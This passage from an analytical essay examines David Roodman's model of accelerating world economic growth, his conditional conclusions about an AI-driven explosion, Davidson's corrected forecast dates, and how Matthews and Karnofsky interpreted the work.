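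While the economy was small, its resources slowly accumulated, and the takeoff came about a thousand years earlier than before. Output then grew so fast that it exhausted the resources, and production collapsed to zero.

Roodman called this scenario "one hopes, unrealistic", mainly because nobody in the simulation reacts to the shortage. Real people might switch to cleaner energy or repair some of the damage, but in the simulation every unit of output does the same harm forever. He also found it awkward to represent depletion as negative investment, though he saw no better way within this kind of model. He gives no empirical basis for the two rates, so the run can't be used to estimate how likely a collapse is.

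The simulation does support a narrower point about the mathematics. Its economy accelerates as history did, and all its inputs respond to output, yet output never becomes infinite. Roodman concluded that projecting infinity is not enough reason to reject every model of accelerating growth, because the infinity can come from leaving out natural resources. This answers Solow's joke about Christmas, but not Davidson's objection, which would apply even if the model's output always stayed finite.

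## What Roodman concluded about explosive growth and AI

In Roodman's fitted model, explosion is "all but inevitable" by the end of the century. His own conclusions are much weaker, and the one about explosive growth is conditional.

### The model's forecast and Roodman's claims

Explosive growth is "all but inevitable" in Roodman's model once its parameters are fitted to the historical data. A year before the 2047 explosion date, GWP on the model's curve reaches $30.7 quadrillion, more than 400 times its 2019 level. Roodman thought the model was the best statistical representation of world economic history he had seen, but he added, "That and a dollar will buy you an apple," meaning that this distinction was worth little by itself.

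Roodman wrote that if the patterns of long-term history continue, another economic explosion will take place, most plausibly through AI, and it "wouldn't reach infinity, but it could be big". He doesn't claim that they will continue, or say whether most technological progress is ahead of us or behind us. He noted that aeronautics changed far more in the fifty years before the moon landing than in the fifty years after it. The slowdown might be permanent, or a pause lasting about a century.

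The condition matters a lot because world growth has been below the model's predictions since about 1960. Roodman's statement could be true even if no explosion ever comes.

Roodman attaches no such condition to his other main conclusion, that the human system is less stable than growth theory suggests. GWP "might someday spike or plunge", or follow some complicated path in between. In the technical paper, he suggests that the infinities may be mainly a sign of this instability. He cites Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette, who had fitted similar curves and argued that an infinity in a model signals a coming change of regime. On this reading, the equation stops working near the explosion because something it leaves out has begun to matter.

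This relies on much of the same theory as a predicted date, including the doubtful assumption that population still responds to output, though it sounds more modest. Roodman wrote that stable models of long-term development are unrealistic. That seems too strong, since Davidson's preferred models are stable and explain the past century better than Roodman's model does.

The possibility of a plunge has even less to do with the fitted curve, in which an economy of 2019's size almost always explodes. Roodman bases it on a separate simulation in which production exhausts natural resources, and on dangers he lists in the paper, such as climate change, nuclear winter and engineered pandemics. These are serious reasons to worry about collapse, but they come from present conditions rather than from the twelve thousand years of GWP data.

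Roodman doesn't give his own probability of explosive growth or say when the AI that might cause it would arrive. He also doesn't explain step by step how AI would raise growth.

### What he thinks an outside view is for

Kahneman and Tversky found that people forecast better when they also consider how similar cases turned out. A team planning a building, for example, should check how long comparable buildings took to finish. Roodman wanted to take a similar approach to forecasting the world economy.

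Garfinkel had doubted that one variable and a few fixed parameters could describe ten thousand years of economic change, and thought that we may be very ignorant. Roodman replied that the feeling was understandable but worth challenging. An outside view can help formally, when experts average it with their other predictions, or informally, when a conflict with those predictions makes people re-examine their assumptions. Roodman uses his model informally, since he never calculates a combined forecast.

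Roodman also limited the claim, saying the psychological research showed better foresight about "at least, the immediate future", a much shorter horizon than a century. He warned against taking the distinction between inside and outside views too seriously, because Hanson's series of exponential phases is arguably an outside view too, and a comparison with bacteria might be one as well. In the same exchange, he said the data were so bad that his mathematics did not obviously give more insight than "hand-wavy verbal debate".

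Forecasters have only one world economy to study, whereas a planner can look at hundreds of finished buildings. Economic growth has sped up markedly perhaps twice in ten thousand years, so any base rate depends heavily on the equation and period the forecaster chooses.

Roodman came closest to stating a personal forecast when he told Garfinkel that his view of growth was "black swan-style", meaning that it pays special attention to rare but extreme events. In his random model, the expected value of future output is infinite. Mixing even a little of that model into a conventional forecast of stagnation therefore makes the combined expectation infinite and, as he put it, raises the perceived odds of extreme outcomes.

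Suppose, in an example that is not Roodman's, that a forecaster gives the model a weight of 5% and puts the rest on slow growth. Half of the model's futures explode by 2047 and nearly all by 2100, so the forecaster's chance of an explosion is about 2.5% by 2047 and 5% by 2100. Expected output is infinite, but it would also be infinite if the weight were one in a million, so it can't be used to judge how seriously to take the model.

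Roodman also accepts that the flow of energy caps output. With a cap, expected output is finite and depends on the height of the cap and the weight given to the model, neither of which he estimates. A small chance of an enormous change can still matter a great deal to someone planning for the long term. That point suited Open Philanthropy, and Roodman ended the introduction to his blog post by urging citizens and funders to lower the odds of bad paths and raise the odds of good ones.

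### His criticism of the conventional forecast

Roodman also criticizes the inside view that growth will settle at 2.5% a year or less. He wrote that it neglects base rates from the longer history and "underestimates the propensity for instability in the human system". Hardly anyone foresaw the agricultural and industrial revolutions. A forecaster in 1700 who assumed growth would stay near its recent rate would have been badly wrong within two centuries.

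Roodman therefore thought it hard to rule out that the steady growth of the industrial era is a temporary departure from acceleration, but he added that it might instead be a transition to slower growth. This is a good argument against being confident in 2.5%, though it gives no reason to expect a higher figure rather than a lower one. It also doesn't weaken the case that slower population growth will hold output back, which is the best-supported part of the inside view.

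These caveats are consistent with the headline result if 2047 only describes where the fitted curve leads. Roodman words the abstract accordingly, writing that "the fit implies" an explosion. But the date is untenable as a forecast, because he rejects the infinity, acknowledges that the equation may have the wrong form, and puts significant weight on the possibility that every acceleration is in the past. The model still gives a reason to doubt that steady growth is the only sensible expectation, and that reason would be much the same if the curve had pointed to 2100.

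Giving such prominence to a precise year still risked misunderstanding. One reader, commenting below a reposted Vox newsletter about the work, thought Roodman had concluded that there was a 50% chance of an infinite explosion before 2047. The reader also considered the study a useful technical improvement that gave no new insight into whether an explosion will happen. This criticism is fair about the date, but the reader overlooked the tests Roodman used to measure where his own model fails.

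### What he says about AI

Roodman mentions AI when discussing his results but does not include it in his equations. He calls it a "wild card" that might permanently change the rate of growth. People might do for the mind what engines did for muscle, by building machines that plan better than a brain while resembling it as little as a 747 resembles a seagull. He points out that computers' basic operations are about a million times faster than the brain's, and that researchers are getting better at making computers work like brains.

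Such machines could open "major new production possibilities". Roodman cites earlier writers on AI for this claim, including Hanson and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, but does not develop the argument himself. A summary of Davidson's report from Open Philanthropy describes a mechanism in which new ideas raise output, some of that output pays for more AI systems, and those systems produce more ideas.

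Roodman's more radical suggestion is about how GWP is measured. In a hundred years, he wrote, AI systems might keep the economic accounts and count the well-being of artificial minds, which would probably far outnumber people, as part of GWP. He admits that this sounds absurd. Measured output could then become enormous partly because the accounts included new kinds of beings, rather than because people had become richer.

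In 2020, Roodman wrote that nobody had made machines as good as people at forming and carrying out effective plans in complex environments. As of late 2026, AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Anthropic studies real coding sessions by counting how many planning and execution decisions users leave to its AI model, Claude.

Roodman also thinks AI could lead to disaster. He mentions an "AI dystopia" in the blog post, in which the creative process behind growth runs amok, and lists "an AI-sparked collapse" in the paper as a conceivable catastrophe alongside nuclear winter. He does not say whether he considers such an outcome more or less likely than an AI boom.

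### Davidson's later dates

Davidson, who studied the model closely for his own work on growth, wrote that Roodman does not literally believe its extrapolations. Davidson was more interested in how others might use them. The model's median year for growth to reach 30% is 2043, and some people had reasoned that if such growth is coming soon and only AI could plausibly cause it, very powerful AI must be coming soon too.

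Davidson objected that the model starts from too high a growth rate. It predicted growth of about 7% for 2020, but the most advanced economies had recently been growing by about 2%. Going from 2% to 7% takes 1.8 doublings of the growth rate, and another 1.8 doublings lead to 24%. Measured in doublings, the forecast therefore starts about halfway to explosive growth. It also skips the slower half, because each doubling of the growth rate takes less time than the one before.

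He therefore forced the model to start from lower growth rates. The last column below is a check that uses only the smooth equation. It takes the time until the explosion and subtracts the roughly six years that come after growth has reached 30%.

| Growth assumed for 2020 | Davidson's median year for 30% growth | Year from the smooth equation |
|---|---|---|
| 7%, the model's own prediction | 2043 | 2040 |
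| 3.5%, the world average over the previous 20 years | about 2075 | 2066 |
| 2%, the rate in the most advanced economies | 2110 or later | 2105 |

For the last row, Davidson got 2110 by multiplying the model's growth rate by 2/7 at every step, and 2120 to 2140 with another adjustment. The simple equation gives slightly earlier years but the same delay, so most of the delay comes from the starting growth rate.

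The 2075 figure seems the fairer correction, because the model describes world output and 3.5% is a rate of world growth. The later dates are more relevant if poor countries finish catching up and the whole world grows at the same rate as the richest countries. Davidson gave the adjusted models more weight than the original as a guide to the next few decades, but he did not say they were better, and he warned that they may overcorrect if recent growth has been unusually slow.

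Roodman's argument about AI does not depend on the exact starting rate. His model is based on the assumption that more output still produces more workers, so using its curve to predict when AI will restore that feedback would be circular.

He added that the same reasoning would have misled people in recent decades, because the predicted date kept moving later. An AI boom might also follow a very different curve from past growth. AI systems can be copied, the resources needed to run them differ from those needed to support a person, and people may not want to hand over their work. Davidson concluded that the model is a useful sign that growth could accelerate dramatically, but otherwise offers little information about when AI will arrive. His conclusion is close to Roodman's conditional claim but does not include a date.

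### Matthews and Karnofsky

Dylan Matthews discussed the study in Vox's Future Perfect newsletter soon after its release. Roodman's earlier reviews had given Matthews firm beliefs, such as that the United States could imprison fewer people without increasing crime, but this one left him thinking that human history is "a beautiful mystery". He correctly told readers that Roodman had made no firm prediction, only "two much more modest observations", and quoted the passages about a possible explosion and instability.

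Other parts of Matthews's account are less accurate. He wrote that the trajectory implies infinite or near-infinite growth over the next few thousand years, but the fitted model implies it within decades. He also concluded that the difference between the best and worst futures "could be quite literally infinite". Roodman says output cannot be infinite, so Matthews is treating a feature of the mathematics as a claim about the world.

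Karnofsky had cited Roodman's projection in a series of essays arguing that this may be the most important century in history. On Cold Takes, he considered how his argument would change if better data showed that growth had not accelerated gradually. Roodman's projection would then need replacing, but Karnofsky's best guess was that the replacement would still show a good chance of explosive growth this century, because Hanson's phases also point to another sharp acceleration. He admitted that there is no strong reason to expect the phases to follow a regular pattern.

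The rest of Karnofsky's case depends less on history. Most growth models imply explosive growth if machines take over both research and the production of goods, whatever happened in ancient economies. He also uses the past to answer people who demand exceptional proof for any break with constant growth, but a history of sudden jumps would answer them nearly as well as a smooth acceleration. He judged that his conclusions would still look "about right", though with somewhat weaker support.

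That seems reasonable for the claim that AI could cause explosive growth. It does not help with the timing, since the growth models describe what would follow from full automation, not when it will happen. Karnofsky's support is also not independent of Roodman, because Karnofsky was his colleague and had commented on drafts of the paper.

### Roodman since 2020

In March 2021 Roodman discussed the work in *Economic history and the road to the singularity*, an episode of a podcast by the TDS team. The host wrote that Roodman's work offers a way to think about how, "and even when", AI may transform the economy. The 2020 documents only outline how this might happen and give no date for AI.

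He seems to have published nothing further on growth and AI since then. The 2026 arXiv posting of the growth paper did not change its conclusions. Apart from his exchange with Garfinkel, the forum posts in *All of David Roodman's Comments + Replies* are mainly about schooling and cost-effectiveness. His 2025 papers in EconPapers' *Details about David Malin Roodman* include one on statistical software and one on an education reform in India.
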